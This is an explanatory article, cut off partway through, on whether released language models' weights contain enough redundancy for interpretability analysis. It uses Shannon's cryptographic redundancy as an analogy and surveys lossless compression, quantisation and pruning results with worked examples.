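# Is there enough redundancy in released language models to analyse the structure of their weights?

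## What is redundancy in a model's weights, and why might an analyst need it?

Redundancy in a language model is whatever an engineer can remove from its weights, or change in them, while keeping its behaviour within a stated tolerance. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and engineers routinely shrink these models by rounding the weights (quantisation), deleting some of them (pruning) or training a smaller copy (distillation). They often measure little loss in performance, so the published files must contain more than the measured behaviour requires.

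Redundancy also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A codebreaker can read an enciphered letter only because ordinary language is redundant. By analogy, an analyst may need some redundancy in a model's weights to find structure in them. Some researchers expect the opposite, that redundancy hides the structure. How much redundancy there is and whether it helps an analyst are separate questions.

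### What the file contains

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them.

Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text. It runs several heads in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how strongly one position draws on another. The value matrix, W_V, selects what to carry across, and the output matrix, W_O, writes the result into the receiving token's vector. The layer's other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, a simple nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and another matrix brings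 the result back to the original width. Many recent models add a third matrix to the MLP. Outside the layers, an embedding matrix turns tokens into vectors, and an unembedding matrix turns the final vectors into probabilities for the next token.

In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries and whose MLPs have 16,384 neurons, each layer has about 67 million attention weights and 134 million MLP weights, so 32 layers hold roughly 6.4 billion. Released files commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which makes this model about 13 gigabytes. In the widely used bfloat16 format, one bit records the sign, eight record the power of two and seven record the fraction. A short configuration file lists the shapes of the matrices, and public code runs the matrix multiplications.

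Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. An analyst who has both can inspect everything in the model, but still has to explain how it produces that behaviour. Someone who uses the model through a chat window sees only the input and output text, and perhaps a few probabilities. The analyst can also record the activations, which are the intermediate values that a particular input produces in every layer. The analyst can study the weight matrices without running the model, or perform an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part and running the model again to see how the output changes.

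### Redundancy in Shannon's sense

The technical idea of redundancy comes from information theory. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), described it as a measure of how far a text can shrink without losing information. In his simplest example, an English writer can leave out the u after q because the reader can always restore it. For messages of N letters, he defined the total redundancy as log G − H(M), where G is the number of possible strings of that length and H(M) is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the message.

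An alphabet of 26 letters can carry at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits per letter. If English text conveys about 1.5 bits per letter, the other 3.2 bits are redundancy. Estimates of redundancy rise when the method captures longer patterns. Shannon's 1949 estimate of about 50% was based on patterns spanning roughly eight letters. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he used experiments in guessing the next letter from the preceding ones, which captured patterns of up to 100 letters and raised the estimate to roughly 75%.

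Shannon's measure concerns lossless compression, which restores every symbol exactly. Lossy compression permanently discards detail, as JPEG does with faint variations in colour, and succeeds if what remains is close enough for the purpose. Most ways of shrinking a model are lossy. For example, nobody can recover the original weights after they have been rounded, and the claim is only that the model behaves almost as before. That claim has to specify the inputs, the measure and the amount of deterioration, since a model might keep its score on a mathematics test but lose its ability to use Welsh.

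### The codebreaker's argument

If a compressor removed every regularity from a message, each remaining bit would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, because any bias or repetition would have allowed further compression. This is why, as *The Physical Limits of Communication* observes, an optimally encoded message looks like random noise to a receiver who does not know the language. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023), a study of how to read signals from unknown senders, concludes that a sender who cannot explain the format should avoid the most compressed form.

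According to *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (2016), ideal compression is unachievable in principle, and messages compressed by practical methods can still show ordered patterns. The amount a compressor saves on a model's weights is therefore only a lower bound on their redundancy. If it saves 30%, at least 30% was redundant, but weights that it can't shrink may still contain redundancy.

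Shannon analysed how redundancy helps a codebreaker. A cipher uses a secret key to turn readable plaintext into ciphertext. The codebreaker can in principle try every key, and each one yields a candidate plaintext. Most candidates are gibberish, and the codebreaker can discard them because language is redundant. If every string of letters were a sensible message, every key would give a sensible message, and no amount of ciphertext would identify the right one. Shannon proved that, for ciphers with as many possible ciphertexts as messages, the information the codebreaker gains about the key cannot exceed the redundancy of the intercepted text. Shannon concluded that nobody could solve such a cipher if the plaintext had no redundancy.

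How much ciphertext does a unique solution take? Shannon called this length the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

Here H(K) is the entropy of the key, which is the logarithm of the number of keys when all keys are equally likely, and D is the redundancy per letter. Pommerening's lecture notes give a short derivation in *Theoretical Security*. With h keys and r letters of ciphertext, the expected number of keys that yield meaningful text is about h × 2^(−rD). That number falls to one when r reaches log₂ h / D.

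In a simple substitution cipher each letter stands for another, so there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, and H(K) is 88.4 bits. If the redundancy D is 3.2 bits per letter, 20 letters of ciphertext still leave about 22 million keys that give readable English. At 28 letters the expected number of such keys drops below one, since 88.4 / 3.2 is 27.6. Pommerening reports that this agrees well with experience of solving such ciphers. Shannon used a lower redundancy, about 2.3 bits per letter, for which the same formula gives 38 letters. But a short message does not contain all 26 letters, so it does not involve the whole key. When Shannon allowed for this he got about 27 letters, and he noted that people can usually find several solutions at 20 letters and almost always only one at 30.

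The formula also implies that a designer can strengthen a cipher by removing redundancy from the message first. Shannon suggested deleting as many vowels as the recipient can restore and enciphering the rest, which he estimated would increase the unicity distance by a factor of perhaps three or four. He added that almost any simple cipher is satisfactory once a device has removed all the redundancy. The similar worry for language models is that a developer could compress a model so thoroughly that its weights would have no redundancy left for an analyst to use.

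### Where the analogy fails

Training produces a model's weights by adjusting them until the outputs are good, not by scrambling a readable original. There is therefore no agreed key and no guarantee of a single correct reading, since two analysts could divide the same matrices differently and both predict the model's behaviour. A codebreaker also has the great advantage of knowing English. Shannon assumed an opponent who knows the type of cipher and the probabilities of the messages, but an analyst of weights has no comparable table of what meaningful weights look like.

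In another respect, the analyst is far better off than someone who receives a compressed message without knowing its format. The message looks like noise to that receiver, but the analyst has the code that runs the file. Even weights with no redundancy would produce outputs on demand, and the analyst could still ablate parts of them and watch the result. The comparison in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) fits this situation better. It likens the weights to the compiled instructions of a large computer program, which an engineer has to turn back into something readable. Someone reverse engineering software can run, pause and alter it, so they depend much less on redundancy in the file.

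Three of Shannon's points about ciphers also apply to language models. He distinguished whether a cipher has a unique solution from how much work it takes to find it, which he called the work characteristic, and noted that this work can differ enormously between two ciphers with keys of the same size. He also warned that a clever analyst can read solutions into a cryptogram. He considered a solution trustworthy if it fits considerably more text than the unicity distance, and suspect if it fits about as much or less. An account of a model is open to the same suspicion if it has many adjustable pieces and has been checked against only a handful of prompts.

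Redundancy also has to be of the right kind, and a recent application to linguistics makes this more explicit than Shannon did. Futrell's *Language Learning as Codebreaking* (2025) treats a child as a codebreaker who must infer a grammar from the sentences it hears. In his derivation, the information that each sentence gives about the grammar equals the uncertainty about the sentence's form minus the uncertainty about its meaning. Predictable meanings therefore help the learner, but predictable forms alone do not and, if anything, reduce what each sentence can teach. Something similar probably holds for weights: a regularity in how the file encodes its numbers may save a lot of disk space without helping an analyst learn what the model computes.

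### Kinds of redundancy

The word covers several different things in a language model. The examples in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Kind | Plain example | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Storage format | Some exponent values occur far more often than others, so a zip-like program gives them shorter codes | None: every bit comes back |
| Numerical precision | An engineer rounds 0.4137 to 0.41, and does the same throughout the matrix | Small changes |
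| Removable weights | An engineer sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero | Small changes, if the choice is good |
| Removable directions | The outputs of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix lie almost entirely in 1,000 directions, so two thinner matrices with half as many weights can replace it | Small changes |
| Removable layers or experts | The model skips one middle layer, or loses an expert (one of several alternative MLPs) that it seldom uses | Small on the inputs tested, perhaps large on others |
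| A smaller model with the same behaviour | A student model with a tenth of the weights learns to reproduce its teacher's answers | Close on the inputs compared |
| Equivalent weight settings | Someone doubles every number in a head's W_V and halves every number in its W_O | None |
| Back-up parts | After the ablation of one attention head, another head supplies the same information | Small while the back-up remains |

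The savings in different rows overlap, so they can't be added together. A weight that can be deleted also needs no precision, and all the other kinds of redundancy may together explain a student model's small size.

An analyst can't find every kind of redundancy with the same tool. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes prunable neurons, which ablation can remove, from redundant neurons, which can be removed only by rearranging the weight matrices. For example, if two neurons always fire together in fixed proportion, deleting either one changes the output, but an engineer can keep the output the same by deleting one and enlarging the other's outgoing weights. Ablation alone can therefore make redundant neurons look necessary. It can also make a working attention head look idle if the model has a back-up, because the back-up takes over when the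 head is ablated and the output may hardly change.

### A foothold or clutter?

Structured analysis breaks the weights into parts with stated roles that together account for the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and testing the descriptions. The goal is often a circuit, a small set of connected parts that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a repeated name.

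Choosing the parts is difficult because neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This describes the activations but doesn't explain how the weights produce them.

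Rival decompositions of a model's weights can be compared by the minimum description length principle, under which the best decomposition is the one that takes the fewest total bits, counting both the decomposition itself and whatever it leaves unexplained. A list of all 6.4 billion weights leaves nothing unexplained but saves no bits, while a one-sentence summary takes almost no bits but leaves nearly everything unexplained. Good decompositions, if they exist, lie between these extremes. Their structure must also be findable, meaning that an analyst can locate and check it with a feasible amount of computation. This distinction between structure that exists and structure that can be found applies to weights the one Shannon drew with his work characteristic.

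The clearest statement of the expectation that redundancy helps an analyst is Marshall and Kirchner's *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024). They argue that a network with a nearly optimal code would reuse each neuron for many concepts and be very difficult to interpret. But real networks also have to withstand noise. Many are trained with dropout, which erases a random fraction of the neurons in each layer. If dropout erases a tenth of the neurons in each of ten layers, a dense code with no redundancy retains about 35% of its capacity (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), while a code with built-in error correction can retain 90% through all ten. Noise therefore pushes networks towards redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner leave open whether this makes networks easier to interpret, because spreading information over many neurons makes any single neuron less informative but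 might help someone who studies the whole layer. Their argument also concerns activations, so applying it to weights requires a further assumption.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues expect redundancy to hinder interpretation. They focus on degeneracy, where many weight settings implement the same function. For example, only the product of W_O and W_V affects a head's output, so the individual entries of either matrix are partly arbitrary, and an analyst who looks for meaning in them may be studying an accident of training. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that trained networks contain much more degeneracy than the cases already known from the architecture, and they propose removing it before interpretation begins. If they are right, a model should become easier to analyse as redundancy is removed, at least until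 the compression starts to damage its behaviour, whereas on the foothold view it should become harder.

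## How many bits does each released weight need?

### Lossless compression

A file in the bfloat16 format (BF16) spends 16 bits on every weight, and a program can save about a third of them while keeping every weight exactly as it was. In this format a weight equals

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The weight 0.15625, for instance, equals 2⁻³ × 1.25, so its exponent field contains 124 and its fraction field 0.25.

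Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of each field in the main weight matrices of recent models. The one-bit sign and seven-bit fraction had nearly full entropy, but the eight-bit exponent carried only about 2.6 bits of information. Only around 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipServ*, found that the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the seven most common covered more than 95%.

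Adding the entropies gives 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, or 66% of the original size. That is the limit for a compressor that encodes each weight separately, and one that used patterns across weights could go lower. Zhang and colleagues' DFloat11 format comes close to this limit by giving the most common exponents the shortest codes and leaving the other bits unchanged. It compressed the 15 models they tested to between 10.9 and 11.5 bits per weight. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes and still produced identical outputs.

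Exponents are predictable because they record only a weight's rough size. One exponent covers all sizes from 1/64 to 1/32, and the next covers 1/32 to 1/16. The weights of a matrix cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so nearly all of them fall into a few of these bands. Very large weights are rare, and each step towards zero halves the width of the band and roughly halves the number of weights in it. The sign and fraction are hard to predict because positive and negative weights are about equally common and weights are spread fairly evenly within each band.

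Random numbers drawn from a bell curve would have almost the same distribution of exponents as real weights. The entropy of their exponents is about 2.5 bits however wide the curve is, and *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives a theoretical range of 1.6 to 2.67 bits for weights of this kind. Fan and colleagues measured 2.57 to 2.74 bits in real models. A file of such random numbers would therefore also shrink by about a third, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from the saving about what a model computes.

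The bits that resist compression are not necessarily informative either. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) compared the signs of the weights in three trained networks, including the language model TinyLlama-1.1B, with matrices of random signs. The singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions, differed very little. When they trained a transformer from scratch, most weights kept their random initial signs to the end, because a weight can only change sign by passing through zero and few did. In further experiments on models with about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger models.

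A sign bit therefore mostly records a random draw made before training. Scrambling the signs would still wreck the finished model, because the other weights adapted to them during training. Sakai and Ichikawa's comparison can't rule out patterns that singular values don't reveal, but it shows that a bit can be incompressible and necessary without reflecting anything specific that the model learnt.

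### How rounding works

Quantisation saves much more space by giving up exact recovery. The simplest method takes a group of weights, lays an evenly spaced grid from the smallest to the largest, and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. With b bits the grid has 2^b points, so the distance between neighbouring points is

step = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

The file stores each weight's position on the grid as a short code. It also stores the grid's step and starting point, so a program can turn the codes back into approximate weights.

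The group of eight weights below runs from −0.06 to 0.09. With 4 bits the step is 0.15 / 15 = 0.01, and with 2 bits it is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | 4-bit value | 2-bit code | 2-bit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.060 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| −0.033 | 3 | −0.03 | 1 | −0.01 |
| −0.012 | 5 | −0.01 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 0.004 | 6 | 0.00 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 0.011 | 7 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.01 |
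| 0.027 | 9 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.046 | 11 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.090 | 15 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.09 |

At 4 bits, no weight changes by more than 0.004. At 2 bits, the largest error is 0.023, four different weights become the same number, and two positive weights become negative.

One unusually large weight, an outlier, can make the grid much coarser for the rest of its group. If the last weight in the table were 0.69 instead of 0.09, the 4-bit step would grow from 0.01 to 0.05, and the other seven weights would round to the same values as in the 2-bit column. Engineers limit this effect by giving each small group of weights its own grid. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses groups of 128. If each group needs a 16-bit step and a 4-bit starting point, those 20 extra bits add 0.16 bits per weight, which matches the 4.16 bits reported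 for the paper's 4-bit models. For a group of eight, the same overhead would be 2.5 bits per weight.

The position of the grid also matters. Some formats centre it on zero, so here it would have to run from −0.09 to 0.09, leaving the points below −0.06 unused. The step would be 1.2 times as large. Rounding errors spread roughly evenly over one step, so their variance is step²/12, which would rise by 44% (1.2² = 1.44). Helcig and colleagues tested both kinds of grid on Llama-3.1-8B, with a strict limit on changes to its output. The off-centre grid met the limit at 5.5 bits per weight, while the centred grid needed 7.0. The number of bits measured therefore depends partly on the rounding method, and a better method may lower it.

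Better methods also let errors cancel. GPTQ, which dates from 2022 and is still widely used, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the errors. Suppose the weights 0.027 and 0.046 always receive equal inputs, so that only their sum, 0.073, affects the output. Rounding them separately to two decimal places gives 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, an error of 0.007. GPTQ would round the first to 0.03, subtract the excess 0.003 from the second, and round the resulting 0.043 to 0.04. The sum is then 0.07, an error of 0.003, although the second weight is further from its original value than with separate rounding. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so GPTQ runs sample text through the model to estimate how a layer's inputs vary together, and sizes each correction accordingly.

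### Results at 4, 3 and 2 bits

Four bits became the usual target around 2023, when GPTQ appeared at a conference and Dettmers and Zettlemoyer published *The Case for 4-bit Precision*. That paper compares models by their total number of bits, so a large model at low precision can be matched against a small one at high precision. Helcig and colleagues call a fixed 4-bit target arbitrary, because rounding harms some models and layers more than others. They set a limit on the harm and look for the fewest bits that stay within it.

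Their method, SLQ, can give each group of layers from 2 to 8 bits per weight. To find the sensitive layers, it starts with the whole model at 8 bits, lowers the groups one after another in random order, and records how much each change disturbs the output. It repeats this for many orders and for each lower precision, then uses the measurements to calculate the allocation that uses the fewest bits. Helcig and colleagues measured the results on seven scores from tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. For comparison, they ran GPTQ with 4 bits in every layer and tested files that other researchers had made with QTIP, a more elaborate method.

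| Model | Method | Bits per weight | Average score relative to 16-bit model | MMLU-Pro score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP | 4 | 97.9% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP | 3 | 96.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | GPTQ | 4.16 | 97.6% | 63.4, 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | SLQ | 4.72 | 100.3% | 63.4, 62.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPTQ | 4.16 | 99.1% | 70.7, 68.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | SLQ | 3.59 | 99.6% | 70.7, 68.9 |
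| Qwen3.5-27B | SLQ | 3.30 | 99.1% | 77.9, 76.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPTQ | 4.16 | 99.8% | 70.8, 70.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SLQ | 3.59 | 99.1% | 70.8, 68.3 |

MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores vary by about 1% between runs because models choose their words partly at random, so a quantised model can score 100.3% of the original's result. The 3.30-bit average for Qwen3.5-27B is somewhat lower than the average for the whole model, because it leaves out the layers that stayed at 16 bits.

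A good average score can hide large losses on individual tests. Qwen3-8B at 4.16 bits kept almost its full score on grade-school mathematics but fell from 71.2 to 60.0 on a version of the knowledge test MMLU. Fan and colleagues cite a case in which a 4-bit format cut a model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 56.0% to 36.2%. Losses can occur even at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues point to a small reasoning model whose average fell from 48.8% to 44.3%, though the engineers had also rounded some of its activations. These losses are real, but both teams were arguing for lossless formats and had every reason to pick bad cases.

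A model needs considerably more precision to keep its probabilities for every next word than to keep only its scores. Helcig and colleagues use the expected acceptance rate to measure how well a quantised model keeps these probabilities. At each position, they take the smaller of the probabilities that the original and quantised models give each likely token, and add these up. If the original model gives "tea" 70% and "coffee" 30%, and the quantised model gives them 60% and 40%, the rate is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. This is the highest rate at which the two models could choose the same token if their random choices were coordinated.

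With a target acceptance rate of about 0.99, the SLQ-compressed models in the table needed between 5.0 and 6.6 bits per weight. Llama-3.3-70B needed 6.55, but only 3.59 to keep its test scores. At 4 bits, QTIP preserved 99.9% of that model's average score but reached an acceptance rate of only 0.954, so roughly one token in 22 would differ even if sampling from the original and compressed models were coordinated as well as possible. Someone who wants to explain the model's exact probabilities therefore can't treat the bits between 3.59 and 6.55 as surplus, even though they aren't needed to keep the test scores.

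Two bits per weight is too few for this method. SLQ could have assigned 2 bits to every layer, but none of the four models got below an average of 3.3 bits while keeping 99% of its score. Results with QTIP on Llama-3.1-8B also suggest steep losses at 2 bits. Going from 4 to 3 bits tripled the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0.017 to 0.051. Another tripling would put 2 bits at about 0.15, but this is a crude extrapolation because the kind of damage can change at low precision. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites research that distinguishes models whose computations only become less precise from models in which essential components stop working.

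### Longer training and larger models

A model's tolerance for rounding depends on how long it trained. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small language models, with 30 to 220 million weights, on between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens. They then applied GPTQ at several precisions and measured how much the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, increased. Their formula for the increase is

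δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the data. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor, e^(1/c).

The exponents a and b turned out to be similar, so the damage from rounding depends mainly on the number of training tokens per weight. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of training compute. Developers often go far beyond this, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight. If a and b were both 0.5, that hundredfold increase would make the damage ten times as large.

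Longer training keeps improving the unquantised model, but by less and less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing, so past some point extra training makes the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this reversal in their most heavily trained small models at low precision. They suggest that a model's weights hold more information as it trains, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found some support for this in the Pythia models, where those with less degenerate weights tended to tolerate less compression.

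The evidence from Kumar and colleagues is strong for small models, with 465 training runs and similar results from two other rounding methods. But they checked their predictions only up to 1.7 billion weights, and they measured loss, not performance on tasks. Rounding methods have also improved since. The constants may not carry over to current models, but the direction of the effect matters for estimating redundancy, because two files of the same size and format can differ greatly in how much of their precision is surplus.

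The formula also predicts that, with the same amount of training data, larger models lose less when quantized. Helcig and colleagues' results are consistent with this: 4-bit GPTQ lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by 2.4% and Qwen3-32B's by only 0.9%. The subtitle of Gupta and colleagues' paper, *Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale*, seems to contradict the prediction, but they measured something narrower.

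Gupta and colleagues gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the right name from earlier in the sentence and raise its logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability. Gupta and colleagues rounded these heads to 4 bits and left the rest of the model at full precision. They then compared the drop in the heads' direct contribution to the answer with the drop in the final output. The final drop is usually smaller, because heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less, and other components contribute more to it.

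In the Pythia family, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.55 at 410 million weights to 0.91 at 12 billion, though not steadily. In OPT, an older family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million weights to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. The larger models therefore compensated for much less of the damage.

This doesn't show that quantising a whole model hurts more as models grow. Gupta and colleagues chose how many heads to round in each model, aiming for similar damage of about 0.5 logits. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the damage stayed below that level even with 170 heads rounded to 4 bits. Total harm depends on how much damage rounding does and how much of it the model repairs. Larger models may suffer less damage but repair a smaller share of it, so both sets of results could be correct. The study also covers only one task in two older model families. Its results suggest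 that a test on a small model may overstate how well the same circuit in a large one withstands rounding.

### Models released at low precision

Some developers publish quantised files themselves. The Qwen team's official 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B kept 99.9% of the original's average score in Helcig and colleagues' tests. An analyst can study either version if the 16-bit original is also available, but if a developer publishes only a 4-bit or 8-bit file, quantisation has already removed most of the surplus precision.

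Dividing a file's size in bits by the number of weights gives a first estimate. This average does not show whether precision varies between layers, as in the 4-bit Qwen3.5-27B, where some layers remain at 16 bits. It also does not show whether the developer rounded a finished model or trained it at low precision from the start.

That difference matters because a model can adapt to rounding during training. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained at lower precision degraded less when rounded further after training. But training at low precision has much the same effect as having fewer weights, so the model is less capable for its size. They estimate that training at 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of computing power, and that going below 4 bits would require more than four times as many weights to reach the same loss. Training at 8 bits might therefore remain attractive for a long time,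 and the models it produces have much less precision to spare than the BF16 files used in most compression studies.

Low-precision files still have some redundancy in their format. In 8-bit files with four exponent bits and three fraction bits per weight, the exponents again follow a narrow pattern. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that such files can be compressed without loss to 55–70% of their original size.

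### Random numbers tolerate rounding too

Tolerance for rounding is weak evidence that the weights contain structure an analyst could use, because a matrix of random numbers tolerates it too. Suppose a matrix contains independent numbers from a bell curve, and we round them in groups of 128. Each group typically spans about 5.2 standard deviations, so a 4-bit grid has a step of 5.2 / 15, or 0.35 standard deviations. Dividing by √12 gives a typical rounding error of 0.10 standard deviations. If the errors are independent of the inputs, they change the matrix's output by about 10%. The same calculation gives about 21% at 3 bits, 50% at 2 bits and 0.6% at 8 bits.

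The matrix has no parts or roles, but its 8-bit version is nearly perfect and its 4-bit version is fairly close. Many of the bits that quantisation saves in a language model can probably be dropped for the same reason. Sixteen bits specify each weight more finely than a sum over thousands of weights requires, whether or not the weights follow any pattern.

A network can also have no spare precision and still be easy to understand. For example, an engineer could build a small network by hand in which every weight is 0 or 1, so that each needs only one bit, and each neuron tests one simple condition. A model that tolerates no further rounding might therefore still have plenty of structure that we can find, and removing a released model's surplus digits need not make it harder to analyse.

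If a model works equally well with its weights rounded to 4 bits, an explanation of it doesn't need to account for the other 12 bits of each weight. For the 6.4-billion-weight model of the previous section, that leaves about 26 billion bits to explain instead of 102 billion. But rounding doesn't change the number of weights or the connections between them.

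## How many weights, layers and experts can be removed?

Engineers can often delete half of a language model's individual weights, or a quarter of its MLPs, with only a modest drop in the scores they usually check. But the pruned models may become unable to write out the solution to a simple arithmetic problem. Pruning leaves an analyst with fewer connections to explain, whereas rounding the weights does not.

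### Single weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. This can go wrong because a small weight may multiply a large input. Wanda, a method from 2023, therefore takes the input into account:

score = |w_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here w_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ measures the size of that input over a sample of text. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

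SparseGPT, also from 2023, lets the remaining weights compensate for a deleted one, as GPTQ does when rounding. It builds on a criterion from the early 1990s, which estimates the damage that remains after the other weights have adjusted:

score = w_j² / [H⁻¹]_jj

The matrix H records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and [H⁻¹]_jj is the jth diagonal entry of its inverse. If the inputs are independent, this score is the square of Wanda's. If input j closely follows another input, the score is lower, because the weight on the other input can make up for most of the effect of removing weight j. The criterion is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the error, not just its slope.

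Suppose a neuron adds up four weighted inputs. The inputs to C and D have a correlation of 0.9, and the others are independent.

| Weight | Value | Typical input size | Magnitude score | Wanda score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.40 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

Magnitude pruning deletes A, Wanda deletes B and the second-order method deletes C. Deleting A causes an average squared error of 1.00 in the neuron's sum, and deleting B causes 0.36. Deleting C would cause 1.44 if nothing else changed, but raising D from 0.50 to 0.86 brings the error down to 0.27.

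In 2023, removing 50% of the weights became the standard target. Gupta (2026) recounts in *Capability-Guided Compression* that Wanda performed competitively at that level without retraining, and that the best methods now reportedly preserve performance at 50 to 60%. Gupta objects that these claims rely heavily on perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Two models with similar perplexity can still differ a lot in how well they answer questions that require knowledge.

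Deleting half the weights shrinks the file by less than half, because the file also has to record which weights are left. If the deletions follow no pattern, this record takes about one bit per original weight. A 16-bit model therefore shrinks to 9 bits per original weight, and a 4-bit model only to 3.

Scattered zeros are also hard for a graphics processor to skip, so engineers often use a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. This is more restrictive than deleting any half of the weights, because each group of four has only six possible patterns and sometimes three of its weights matter. A looser version, 4:8, requires four zeros in every eight weights, which allows 70 patterns, compared with 36 for two groups of four.

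He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, tested Wanda with free deletion and with both patterns. They used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems for which the model has to write out a solution. As they removed more weights, performance fell much more on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. The 50% figure from 2023 therefore holds only for some uses of a model.

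As with rounding, random numbers show some of the same tolerance. In a matrix of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the half closest to zero contributes 7% of the sum of squares, so deleting it changes the output by about 27% if the inputs are independent. The 2:4 pattern changes the output by about 36%, roughly as much as deleting the smallest 60% of the numbers without a pattern. Rounding random numbers to between 2 and 3 bits causes errors of similar size.

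Trained matrices don't contain many weights that are already close to zero. *Sparsity Induction for Accurate Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason direct pruning disrupts a model, and proposes adjusting the model to make it sparser before deleting any weights. The zeros would then partly result from that adjustment, so an analyst couldn't assume that they reveal how the original model divided up its computation.

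### Directions within a matrix

A matrix may contain few dispensable weights but many dispensable directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along one direction, v, multiplies it by a singular value, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. Truncated SVD keeps only the first r terms, and no other matrix built from r terms has a smaller total squared error.

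Truncating a matrix's singular value decomposition saves a smaller share of its space than the share of directions discarded. A matrix with m rows and n columns holds m × n numbers, while keeping r terms of the decomposition takes about r × (m + n). In Mistral-7B, the MLP matrix that expands the vectors is 4,096 × 14,336. It has 4,096 singular values, but truncation saves space only if r is below 3,186. To save 10% of the space, an engineer must discard 30% of the directions.

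Plain truncation usually does serious damage at that level. *LatentLLM* (2025) reports results for several models in the older OPT family, including a small one with a perplexity of 26.6 on ordinary web text. Compressing that model by 10% with plain SVD raised its perplexity to 274.6, while a version of SVD that took the model's typical inputs into account raised it to 45.0. At 40% compression, perplexity was 1,637 with plain SVD and 608 with the other version.

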